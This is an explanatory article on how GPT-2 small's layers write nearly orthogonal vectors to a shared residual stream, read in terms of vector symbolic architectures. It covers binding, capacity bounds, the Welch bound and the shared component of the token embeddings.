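# Vector symbolic architectures in transformers: how GPT-2's layers write to and read from nearly orthogonal directions

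## GPT-2's residual stream and the idea of a vector symbolic architecture

A vector symbolic architecture, or VSA, is a scheme for computing with symbols by representing each one as a high-dimensional vector, which is a long list of numbers. Adding the vectors stores a set of symbols, and transforming a vector before adding it records what part its symbol plays. Researchers in cognitive science and computing have built VSAs since the 1990s, choosing every operation by hand. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead learned its internal representations through training. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) argued in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that the smallest version of the model had learned something similar to a VSA, and that its layers pass results to one another by adding nearly orthogonal vectors to a shared running sum.

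Two vectors are nearly orthogonal when their cosine similarity is close to zero. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The small version has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Its weights are public and it fits on a laptop, so much of the research on how language models work internally starts with it.

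At every position in the text, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, a token embedding that depends only on the token and a position embedding that depends only on the token's position. Twelve layers, usually numbered 0 to 11, then act on the stream in order. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block takes the current stream as input, computes a new vector of 768 numbers, and adds it to the stream without overwriting what was already there.

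The attention block, which has 12 heads, is the only part that moves information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with its own key and the key at every earlier position. A softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses those weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to 768 numbers. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results together and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same calculation as 12 independent heads each adding its own output to the stream.

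The MLP block works on one position at a time. It has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Each neuron takes the dot product of its 768 input weights with the stream, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a nonlinear function whose output is near zero for clearly negative inputs. It then multiplies its 768 output weights by the function's output and adds the resulting vector to the stream.

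Before each block, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to a copy of the residual stream, leaving the stream itself unchanged. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. The rescaling and shifting can be merged into the weights that follow. Knittel and colleagues note that the division doesn't affect the angles between vectors but the subtraction can, so an account in terms of directions requires the entries of a typical stream vector to have a mean near zero.

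After layer 11 and one last LayerNorm, the model takes the dot product of the stream with one vector per vocabulary entry. These products are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The matrix of output vectors, called the unembedding, is the transpose of the embedding matrix in GPT-2, so the vector that represents a token at the input is also used to score it at the output. If the layers added nothing, the stream would still point towards the token just read, and the model would tend to predict that token again. To predict a different token, the layers have to add enough to outweigh the original embedding.

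Leaving LayerNorm aside, one line describes the whole arrangement. At a given position, the stream that enters layer L is

x_L = e + p + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_{L-1} + m_{L-1})

where e is the token embedding, p the position embedding, and a_k and m_k the vectors that the attention and MLP blocks of layer k have added. The attention block of layer L takes x_L as input and the MLP block takes x_L + a_L. Setting L to 12 gives the final stream. Each a_k is itself a sum of 12 head outputs and a bias, and each m_k a sum of 3,072 neuron outputs and a bias. So the final vector adds up two embeddings, 144 head outputs, 36,864 neuron outputs and 24 biases, all in 768 numbers.

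That is 48 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues made the same calculation for a 50-layer model. Halfway up, the stream has about 100 times as many neurons below it as it has dimensions, and as many again above it. There are too few dimensions for each neuron to have its own. If the stream is to carry many separate results, they have to overlap, and later layers have to be able to pick out the one they need. VSA researchers had already been working on much the same problem.

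### Symbols as vectors

These schemes descend from the tensor product that Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. To associate two vectors of n numbers, Smolensky took their outer product, the table of all n² products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. The vectors can be recovered exactly, but the representation grows with every level of nesting. Later schemes compress the table to n numbers and accept some error. Gayler gave the family its name in 2003, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing, a name that *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2021) traces to a 2009 article by Pentti Kanerva.

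Vector symbolic architectures can represent symbols with random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) puts the chance of an angle between 85 and 95 degrees at almost one when the vectors have 10,000 real entries. A designer can therefore draw a new random vector for each new symbol and be nearly certain that it resembles none of the old ones.

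Bundling means adding vectors so that the sum stays similar to each of them. Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, give an example in which five words are each assigned a vector of ten entries, all +1 or -1. The sum of "smart" and "girl" has a dot product of 12 with each of those two words, against -8 with "saw", -4 with "gray" and 4 with "elephant". The two members stand out, though chance overlaps are large with only ten entries and matter much less in longer vectors. When six random vectors of 1,000 entries are added, the dot product of the sum with a member is 1,000 plus noise. With a non-member, it is only noise, typically 70 or 80 in size. Ordinary addition doesn't preserve its members this way. If six integers add up to 143, nobody can tell from the total whether 17 was one of them.

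However, a sum doesn't preserve order, so "the smart girl saw the gray elephant" and "the smart elephant saw the gray girl" produce the same bundle. To distinguish them, a VSA needs binding, which combines a content vector with a role vector to produce a vector that resembles neither. Gayler notes that binding destroys similarity, whereas superposition preserves it. Unbinding recovers the content from the bound vector and the role.

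A two-item record, simplified from an example of Kanerva's that Schlegel and colleagues also use, shows the operations working together. Two roles (CAPITAL, CURRENCY) and two contents (WASHINGTON, DOLLAR) each get a random vector of 1,000 entries, each +1 or -1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

1. Bind each content to its role: CAPITAL ⊙ WASHINGTON and CURRENCY ⊙ DOLLAR. Each product is again a vector of 1,000 plus and minus ones, and resembles neither of its factors.
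2. Bundle the two products: USA = CAPITAL ⊙ WASHINGTON + CURRENCY ⊙ DOLLAR.
3. To ask for the currency, unbind by multiplying the record by CURRENCY. Every entry of CURRENCY times itself is 1, so the role cancels out of the second term: CURRENCY ⊙ USA = DOLLAR + CURRENCY ⊙ CAPITAL ⊙ WASHINGTON. The leftover product resembles no known symbol and acts as noise.
4. Compare the result with every symbol on a stored list. The dot product with DOLLAR is 1,000, give or take about 32. With PESO, WASHINGTON or anything else it is zero, give or take about 45. The answer is DOLLAR.

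*Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports the same query with sparse vectors and a different binding operation. Again, only the dollar vector overlapped significantly with the result.

Step 4 is clean-up, which compares a noisy vector with a stored list and returns the closest entry. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, explains why such systems need it. A sum of bound pairs contains enough information to recognise its members but not enough to reconstruct them, so the system must store clean copies elsewhere. Plate kept all the known vectors in an array and found the best match by taking the dot product of the noisy vector with each one.

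Binding also works with inexact cues. If the vector for "monetary unit" is similar to the one for "currency", querying the record with it still gives something close to DOLLAR. One multiplication can also compare whole records. If a second record describes Mexico using the same roles, the product of the two records contains DOLLAR ⊙ PESO among its terms. Multiplying that product by DOLLAR gives PESO, which answers Kanerva's question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" without looking up the role. Schlegel and colleagues point out that this shortcut depends on a binding that undoes itself when applied twice. Other schemes have to find the role first and then query the second record with it.

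The variants differ in the numbers they use and in how they bind vectors. Schlegel and colleagues benchmarked eleven implementations. Angioli, Kymn and colleagues later tested another, the 2014 modular scheme in the last row, in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025).

| Scheme | Entries of the vectors | Binding | Unbinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary spatter code (Kanerva) | 0 or 1 | exclusive-or | exclusive-or again, exact |
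| Multiply-Add-Permute (Gayler) | ±1, integers or reals | entry-by-entry product | same product again, exact for ±1 |
| Holographic reduced representation (Plate) | reals | circular convolution | circular correlation, approximate |
| Its frequency-domain form (Plate) | complex numbers of length one | adding angles | subtracting angles, exact |
| Context-dependent thinning (Rachkovskij and Kussul) | 0 or 1, mostly 0 | logical OR, then thinning | none; search for similar symbols |
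| Vector-derived transformation binding | reals | product with a matrix built from the other vector | transpose of that matrix, approximate |
| Matrix Binding of Additive Terms, MBAT (Gallant and Okaywe) | reals or ±1 | product with a fixed matrix | inverse of the matrix |
| Modular composite representation | integers from 0 to r-1 | addition modulo r | subtraction modulo r |

MBAT is the one that matters for GPT-2, because a transformer is full of fixed matrices and has few other means of binding anything. In the basic version there is a single matrix M, and each further application of it marks a further step back in a sequence: the phrase about the girl carries M twice, the verb carries it once, and the phrase about the elephant not at all. In a variant each role has a matrix of its own. The record then becomes

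USA = M_capital · WASHINGTON + M_currency · DOLLAR

and multiplying by the inverse of M_currency returns DOLLAR plus a noise term.

Gallant and Okaywe filled their matrices with random numbers because they wanted to show that binding could work in the brain without a precise wiring plan for large numbers of synapses. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) describes a practical problem with this approach. One random matrix may have much larger entries than another, so the phrase it binds dominates the rest, and repeated multiplication makes the imbalance worse. Random orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve all lengths and angles. Their inverse is also their transpose, so unbinding requires no extra computation to find the inverse.

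### The proposed correspondence

Johannes Knittel and Hanspeter Pfister of Harvard, Tushaar Gangavarapu of Cornell and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research presented this proposal in December 2024. They match the parts of the model to VSA operations roughly as follows.

| In a VSA | In GPT-2 | How the match works |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for symbols | Token embeddings; the output vectors of heads and neurons | Nearly orthogonal, but learned, so related tokens point in similar directions |
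| Bundling | Every addition to the residual stream; the weighted average inside a head | The sum stays similar to each vector in it |
| Unbinding | W_Q, W_K and W_V in each head | Each matrix transforms the stream so that one "package" of contents is ready for comparison or copying |
| Binding | W_O in each head; the output matrix of each MLP block | The result goes back into the stream along directions specific to that layer |
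| Similarity test | An MLP neuron | A dot product with the input weights, with the bias as threshold |
| Clean-up | The unembedding and the final softmax | A dot product with all 50,257 token vectors, and the strongest direction gets the highest probability |

Bundling is the easiest part of the comparison to accept, because GPT-2's layers add their outputs to a common vector regardless of training. Training determines whether those outputs differ enough in direction to be recovered. The similarity test is nearly as easy to accept, because a neuron computes a thresholded dot product. Whether the neuron's weights resemble vectors that other parts of the model have written remains an open question.

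Knittel and colleagues describe the final step as finding out which direction is strongest, and the label "clean-up" in the last row is not their term for it. The term still fits closely, because Plate's array of stored vectors and GPT-2's unembedding both compare their input with every item on a fixed list by dot product. The softmax returns a probability for each token, whereas Plate's memory returned a single clean vector. This difference disappears when the model generates text, because sampling picks one token and that token's embedding enters the next position free of noise. The paper uses the word "cleaning" for a different process, in which the biases of the attention and MLP blocks may help to dilute the original token embedding so that it no longer dominates the final scores.

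The binding and unbinding rows depend most on interpretation. In their favour, the mathematical requirement is loose. Knittel and colleagues observe that a matrix need not be exactly orthogonal, only close enough to preserve most dot products. But if random matrices can bind, showing that GPT-2's matrices can too is only weak evidence that the model uses them this way. The paper's definition also contains a slip. It says that the sum Mc₁ + c₂ is similar to M⁻¹c₁ as well as to Mc₁ and c₂, but in general it is not similar to M⁻¹c₁ unless M is close to its own inverse. Unbinding relies on the fact that applying M⁻¹ to the whole sum gives a vector similar to c₁.

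Five months before the December paper, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) had already linked attention to matrix binding in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, which compared the output of an attention layer to MBAT. They suggested thinking of each matrix as defining a "slot" in the stream, where one layer can put data for another to retrieve. They called the analogy suggestive but not exact, partly because a single head's output matrix has low rank and so cannot carry a whole 768-dimensional vector. The December paper added measurements on a real model's weights.

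Knittel and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They tested only GPT-2 small, and say further experiments are needed to confirm the same behaviour in related and more recent models. They deliberately kept to very simple techniques and avoided sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into separate features, because these bring assumptions of their own. Their search for connections between layers was greedy and assumed that single neurons often stand for single things, so it could not produce a full map. They also say the nearly orthogonal vectors may not correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

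### Aligned readers, orthogonal messages

The paper's conclusion describes layers "writing and reading nearly orthogonal vectors". Taken literally, that sounds self-defeating, because a component that reads along a direction orthogonal to what another has written gets nothing from it.

A neuron or head adds its output to the residual stream along its write vector and takes its input from the stream along its read vector. Suppose two neurons have write vectors a and b, each of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. If the first adds 5 units along a and the second adds 3 units along b, the stream contains 5a + 3b. A later neuron whose read vector is a computes a dot product of 5 + 3 × 0.04, or 5.12. This is almost exactly the first neuron's message, with 0.12 of interference from the second. A neuron whose read vector is b gets 3.2. One whose read vector is -a gets -5.12, which carries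 the same information with the sign reversed and is useful for a neuron that should stay inactive whenever a is present. A neuron whose read vector is orthogonal to both a and b gets zero.

A reader and its writer must be aligned, with a cosine similarity well above or below zero, for the reader to pick up the message. Different messages that share the stream must be nearly orthogonal to each other, or each reader picks up too much of the other messages. Knittel and colleagues tested these two requirements separately, although their wording sometimes conflates them. To test for orthogonality, they compared the vectors within a matrix with one another, for example the output vectors of one MLP block. To look for communication, they searched for earlier write vectors with a high similarity to a given neuron's input weights.

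Elhage and colleagues had already described this reading and writing in terms of virtual weights. These are the product of an earlier layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, and they measure how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one has written, however many layers lie between them. If the earlier layer writes into a subspace that the later one does not read, the product is zero and the two do not interact. With tens of thousands of neurons in the model, most pairs presumably do not communicate. Their read and write vectors should then be nearly orthogonal, so an average over all pairs would reveal little about communication. The evidence has to come from the minority of pairs that align more closely than expected by chance.

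An attention head reads and writes through 64 dimensions, so its output can occupy a small subspace, while a neuron's output lies along a single line. A head is aligned with a later component when the subspace it writes to overlaps with the one that component reads from. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found channels of this type, in which layers write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read.

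The same rule applies to binding. If a head has written Mv, the content v transformed by the head's output matrix M, then a later neuron needs Mv as its read vector to detect it, because the dot product of v with Mv is close to zero. If M is orthogonal, the dot product of the stream with Mv equals the result of unbinding the stream and then taking its dot product with v. A single neuron can therefore test for one content in one role without a separate unbinding step.

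## How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit, and how many can be added together

For GPT-2's residual stream to work like a VSA's bundle, its 768 dimensions must hold the write vectors of 36,864 neurons with little overlap, and a reader must be able to find one vector in a sum of many. The space has plenty of room for directions, but a sum can hold only about nine vectors if they are random and a reader has to check for every token in the vocabulary.

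### The cosine of two random vectors

The cosine between two vectors that point in independent random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between the vectors, so we can assume that one of them has length one and lies along the first coordinate axis. If the other also has length one, the cosine is its first coordinate. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the mean is 0, the standard deviation is the square root of that average, 1/√d.

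For random pairs of vectors with d = 768, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.036. The distribution is nearly normal, so 95% of pairs have a cosine between -0.071 and 0.071, which puts them within about four degrees of a right angle. Roughly one pair in 180 has a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. In the 64 dimensions inside an attention head, the standard deviation is 0.125, so a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable there, but in the full residual stream it is more than five standard deviations from zero.

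The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions has an expected value of 0 and a root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared cosine) of 1/√d. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) incorrectly gives 1/√d as the expected cosine.

Searching through more pairs raises the largest cosine expected by chance. If a researcher compares one neuron's read vector with 36,864 random vectors, the best match will typically have a cosine of about 0.15 in absolute value.

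### More directions than dimensions

At most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other in d dimensions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number grows exponentially with d. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, give a short argument for vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or -1. The chance that a particular pair has an absolute cosine of μ or more is at most 2·exp(-μ²d/2). A set of n vectors contains fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps this much is at most n²·exp(-μ²d/2). Whenever this bound is below 1, there must be a set of n vectors in which every overlap is smaller than μ. With 768 dimensions and one vector for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the bound is below 1 at μ = 0.24.

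The usual citation for this fact is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. In the version Luisto uses, a linear map can take any n points into a space of more than 8·ln(n)/ε² dimensions while changing every squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε. Applied to the perpendicular axes of a much larger space, the map produces nearly perpendicular vectors in the smaller one. But the guarantee is of almost no use at GPT-2's size. Luisto calculates that for overlaps of up to a third, it gives just 13 vectors in 768 dimensions, where the coordinate axes already provide 768 exactly perpendicular ones. For overlaps of up to 0.1, it gives more vectors than there are axes only in spaces of around 30,000 dimensions or more. The guarantee is weak because the lemma has to preserve distances in any set of points, which is much harder than finding one good set of directions.

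Upper limits are no more helpful. Each direction occupies a patch on the surface of a sphere, and dividing the total area by the area of a patch gives a limit of about 10¹³⁴ directions with overlaps up to 0.1. The same calculation gives a limit of about 10¹¹⁶ for exactly perpendicular directions, although the true maximum is 768.

Luisto therefore built sets of vectors on a computer, in the most successful cases by starting from random ones and repeatedly nudging them apart. The best set of 3,000 vectors in 768 dimensions had no overlap above 0.057, and the best set of 8,000 none above 0.082. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran a similar optimisation in spaces of 32 to 4,096 dimensions and fitted a formula to the results:

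n ≈ d · exp(dε²/1.293)

where ε is the largest overlap in the set. For 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions the formula gives 0.063, tighter than Luisto's best. It also shows how strongly the count depends on the tolerance: about 3,400 vectors fit at ε = 0.05 and about 290,000 at ε = 0.1. The larger figure is an extrapolation, since Guha optimised at most 8,000 vectors at this dimension. Guha also stresses that room for a direction doesn't mean that a model has learned to use it.

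### The Welch bound

Optimisation can greatly reduce the largest overlap in a set of vectors, but it can reduce the average overlap much less. The limit is the Welch bound, which follows from a few lines of linear algebra.

1. Put the dot products of n unit vectors into an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n.
2. The vectors live in d dimensions, so at most d of the table's eigenvalues differ from zero. None is negative, and they also add up to n.
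3. The sum of the squares of d numbers with a fixed total is smallest when they are all equal. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/d.
4. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtract the n ones on the diagonal and divide by the n(n-1) remaining entries.

The average squared overlap is therefore at least (n-d)/(d(n-1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root-mean-square overlap, so it is at least the square root of this expression, a bound that Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) state in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. A set of vectors reaches this bound only if all its overlaps are equal in size, which is possible for at most d(d+1)/2 real vectors, or 295,296 for d = 768.

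One MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 output vectors. Their root-mean-square overlap can't be lower than 0.031, and for random vectors it is 0.036. For 50,257 vectors, the minimum is 0.0358 and the random value is 0.0361, so choosing the vectors more carefully than at random would barely reduce the overlap.

| Vectors in 768 dimensions | Lowest possible root-mean-square overlap | Root-mean-square overlap, random vectors | Largest overlap, random vectors (Guha's fit to the best of 1,000 draws) | Largest overlap, best set found (Luisto) |
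|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.032 |
| 3,000 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| 8,000 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.082 |

A root-mean-square overlap near 0.036 in a trained model would mean that its vectors are spread about as evenly as random ones. It wouldn't show that training had pushed them apart, because random vectors are already spread almost as evenly as possible. A value well above 0.036 would mean that the vectors are concentrated in part of the space.

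### Reading one vector out of a sum

Suppose the residual stream contains the sum of k random unit vectors in d dimensions, and a layer tests for one of them by taking its dot product with the stream. That vector contributes exactly 1 to the result. Each of the others contributes its cosine with that vector, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. These contributions are independent, so their variances add, and the total interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). In 768 dimensions, that is 0.11 for nine vectors and 0.36 for a hundred.

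The reader now has to tell two bell curves apart. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* labels them "hit", which here is centred on 1, and "reject", centred on 0. Thomas and colleagues put the threshold halfway, at 1/2. A vector that isn't in the sum passes the test only if the interference exceeds 1/2, and the chance of that is at most about exp(-d/(8k)). With N candidates to check, the expected number of false alarms stays below one if

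k < d/(8 ln N)

For GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, this is 768/(8 × 10.8), or about nine. Nine is a little safer than the formula suggests, because the exponential overestimates the tail of a normal curve. With the exact curve, about one wrong token passes the test in every ten sums of nine vectors. Doubling the sum to 18 vectors raises this to about 27 wrong tokens per sum.

Picking the best match is easier than applying a threshold. It works when exactly one candidate is right, as in a VSA's clean-up step. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, give the probability that the right candidate gets the highest score:

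p = ∫ φ(h) · Φ(h + s)^(N-1) dh

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and s = √(d/k) is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the interference. At GPT-2's dimensions and vocabulary size, the right token scores highest about 90% of the time with 25 items in the sum, 40% with 50 items and 8% with 100.

Some published capacities are higher because they allow more errors. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) uses simulations to estimate the safe number of items at about 25, 50 and 100 for 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, which would suggest about 75 for GPT-2. But its threshold is only two standard deviations above zero, so about 2% of absent vectors pass it. That error rate may be fine with a few dozen candidates, but with GPT-2's vocabulary it would mean more than 1,100 false alarms.

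A single MLP neuron tests for just one vector, so it can also tolerate a higher false alarm rate. If 1% is acceptable, the halfway threshold works with up to 35 vectors in the sum. Across a layer of 3,072 neurons, that rate still produces about 30 false alarms at every position in the text.

### Typical sets and worst cases

Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026) proved in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that when a VSA stores k items as a plain sum of random ±1 vectors, a dimension proportional to k·ln(N/δ) is enough to identify which of N candidates are in the sum, with at most a probability δ of any error. This supports the k·ln N scaling in the estimate d = 8k·ln N but doesn't establish the constant 8.

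They found the same rate for a VSA that rounds every entry of the finished sum to +1 or -1. Rounding after each addition is far worse. After r vectors have been added, each entry of the first vector matches the bundle's entry with probability 1/2 + 1/2^r. For ten vectors this is 0.501, barely above chance. GPT-2 never rounds its residual stream to +1 or -1, so its early writes don't fade in this way.

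These bounds apply to a set of items chosen without regard to the random vectors, so the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) instead requires the readers to work for every possible set of k items, including sets whose overlaps all have the same sign. The required dimension then grows roughly with k² instead of k. By the rule of Thomas and colleagues, a halfway threshold is safe for every set of k items if no overlap reaches 1/(2k). With 50,257 random vectors and overlaps of up to 0.24, this rule covers sets of at most two items.

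Garg and colleagues also distinguish the information a vector contains from the information a dot product can recover. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a dimension of about k·ln(N/k) is enough to recover every set from its sum. But the decoder then has to search for the combination of known vectors that reproduces the sum with the least total weight, which an MLP neuron can't do in one step. They also proved that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear reader doesn't improve on the k² rate. A stream may therefore contain information that the next layer has no simple way to use.

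For clean reading, each read vector must have a small dot product with the write vectors of other components. Nearly orthogonal write vectors are enough for this, but they aren't necessary. For example, suppose c₁, c₂, and so on are nearly orthogonal unit vectors, and a and b are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ. If each component writes along cᵢ + 3a and its reader reads along cᵢ + 3b, any two write vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and each read vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own write vector. The readings are still exactly what they would be if each component and its reader both used cᵢ alone, because a and b contribute nothing to the dot product between any read vector and any write vector.

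The drawback of this arrangement is that each vector is more than three times as long as it needs to be. Garg and colleagues showed that if read and write vectors are all held to a length near 1, they have to line up in the familiar way. GPT-2's weights aren't restricted like this, so a high average cosine among its write vectors would not by itself rule out clean communication.

### Why most writes must be near zero

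If each of the 36,864 neurons had added a unit vector in a random direction by the end of the last layer, the interference would have a standard deviation of √(36,864/768), or 6.9. The signal would be 1, so no threshold could pick out a single neuron's contribution.

Real writes differ in strength. If the vectors in the sum have lengths s₁, s₂, …, the interference has a standard deviation of √((s₁² + s₂² + …)/d). The limit therefore applies to the sum of the vectors' squared lengths rather than to their number. Nine writes at full strength cause as much interference as 900 at a tenth of that strength, or all 36,864 at 1.6% of it. If the signal is twice as strong, it can be read against four times the total. For a reader to find one message among 50,257 candidates, everything else in the stream is "near zero" enough if its squared lengths add up to no more than about nine times the message's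 squared length.

Liu and colleagues saw the same proportionality in small networks that they trained to compress 1,000 possible features into 63 dimensions. The reconstruction error rose roughly in proportion to the average number of features active at once, and the most frequent features ended up with the smallest overlaps. GPT-2's training could likewise have reduced the overlap between vectors that most often appear together, but it could also have given related tokens similar vectors, which adds interference. The estimate of nine assumes random vectors, so GPT-2's actual limit may be higher or lower.

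Some of what GPT-2 adds to the stream hardly counts towards the total. The biases of the attention and MLP blocks are the same at every position, so apart from LayerNorm's rescaling, they shift what a neuron reads by a constant, which the neuron's own bias can cancel. Neurons also write almost nothing when their input is clearly negative. But an attention head's weights always add up to one, so it writes little only when the values it averages are small or cancel out.

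## How orthogonal GPT-2's embeddings and weights are

As far as published plots can show, GPT-2's neurons write in directions about as spread out as the random ones assumed in the capacity estimates. Its token embeddings are less spread out. Pairs of them have an average cosine similarity of 0.27, mainly because all the embeddings share a component.

### The Gram-matrix test

Knittel and colleagues tested for near orthogonality by multiplying GPT-2's matrices by their own transposes. If the rows of a matrix M are the vectors being tested, MMᵀ is their Gram matrix, the table of their dot products. This is the same table used to derive the Welch bound, except that the diagonal contains the vectors' squared lengths instead of ones. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, every entry off the diagonal would be zero.

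They did this for the token embeddings, the attention matrices and the output matrices of the MLP blocks, and reported "strong diagonals with minimal artifacts" in every case. They printed plots for some of the attention heads and MLP blocks, but the MLP plots show only the top left corner because the full table has 3,072 rows. They did not plot the embeddings or report the size of the off-diagonal entries. They also found that the output biases of the attention and MLP blocks are nearly orthogonal to the token embeddings, and that the attention bias is much larger in the last layer than in the others.

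Random matrices of the same shapes would give almost the same plots. Their typical cosine of 0.036 looks blank on a colour scale that runs up to 1, and an MLP block's write vectors couldn't be much closer to perpendicular than that. A head's 64 vectors could be exactly perpendicular, but the difference wouldn't be visible on a plot. GPT-2's weights also started out as random numbers, so plots made before training would have shown the same diagonals. The plots show that GPT-2 meets a condition VSAs rely on, but they aren't evidence that training produced it.

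Small overlaps that are hard to see in a plot can also matter. Suppose the stream contains 100 unit vectors, and each has a cosine of +0.05 with some neuron's read vector. Because these overlaps have the same sign, they add up to 5, which is five times the signal from one vector the neuron is meant to detect. Random overlaps would add up to only about 0.36. The average signed off-diagonal cosine would therefore be more informative than the plots.

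### The shared part of the token embeddings

In 2025, Luisto calculated the cosine between every pair of GPT-2's token embeddings. The mean is 0.270 and the standard deviation 0.054, and half of all pairs fall between 0.235 and 0.302. A typical pair is about 74 degrees apart. Zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so hardly any pair is as close to a right angle as two random vectors usually are. This contradicts Knittel and colleagues' statement that the embeddings are nearly orthogonal. All 13 models in Luisto's comparison have a positive mean, from 0.02 for RoBERTa-base to 0.53 for DistilBERT.

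A positive mean implies a shared component, and its size follows from the mean cosine:

1. Divide each embedding by its length to get unit vectors u₁, u₂, and so on.
2. Let m be the average of these unit vectors.
3. The dot product of m with itself is the average of uᵢ·uⱼ over all pairs, which is 0.27. (This includes each token paired with itself, but those pairs are too few to matter.)
4. The length of m is therefore √0.27, or 0.52.

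So a typical embedding has a component along one common direction that is about half as long as the embedding itself. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured this more directly in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They found that GPT-2 small's token vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector. After they subtracted the mean from every vector, the average cosine was -0.005.

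Removing the shared part leaves vectors whose directions are much closer to random. The shared part accounts for 27% of an embedding's squared length, so the remainder accounts for 73%. Dividing the cosines' standard deviation of 0.054 by 0.73 gives an upper estimate of about 0.074 for the standard deviation of the cosines between remainders, compared with 0.036 for random vectors.

Knittel and colleagues checked for an offset and reported that the mean of the embeddings, and of the stream vectors for a number of prompts, is near zero, below 0.05. This figure is per coordinate, so the offset could still be substantial. A vector with 0.05 in each of its 768 entries has a length of 0.05 × √768, or about 1.4, which is over a third of the typical embedding length of 3.96.

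If the figure is the mean of a vector's entries, which LayerNorm subtracts, it also reveals an offset only in the direction where all entries are equal. For example, a vector with 384 entries of +0.074 and 384 of -0.074 has a mean of zero but a length of 2.05, about the same as GPT-2's shared component.

The offset probably comes from Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Each training step moves the correct token's output vector towards the final stream vector and all the other tokens' vectors away from it. In plain gradient descent these moves add up to zero, so the mean vector stays where it is. Adam divides each move by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been. This measure differs from token to token, so the moves no longer cancel and the vectors drift together. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the drift to Adam by analysing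 these updates. The drift arises in the output vectors, but GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so its input embeddings have it too.

### Where the shared part cancels

Write each token's vector as eᵢ = μ + rᵢ, where μ is the mean vector and rᵢ is specific to the token. If h is the final stream vector after LayerNorm, the token's logit is

eᵢ·h = μ·h + rᵢ·h

The first term is the same for all 50,257 tokens. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so this term doesn't affect the probabilities. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that μ·h is the mean logit. Subtracting μ from every output vector makes the mean logit zero and leaves the model's predictions and training loss unchanged.

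An MLP neuron doesn't compare tokens with each other, so nothing cancels in the MLP. A neuron whose read vector is one token's normalised embedding receives an input of 1 from that token and about 0.27 from any other. Its bias can only approximately offset the 0.27, because LayerNorm divides by a different standard deviation at each position.

In attention, the shared part of the keys cancels in the softmax, because it adds the same amount to a query's score with every key (again leaving LayerNorm's division aside). The shared part of the query doesn't cancel, because its dot product with each key is different. For the same reasons, the bias of W_K cancels but the bias of W_Q doesn't, although Knittel and colleagues say that both can be ignored because they only add a constant.

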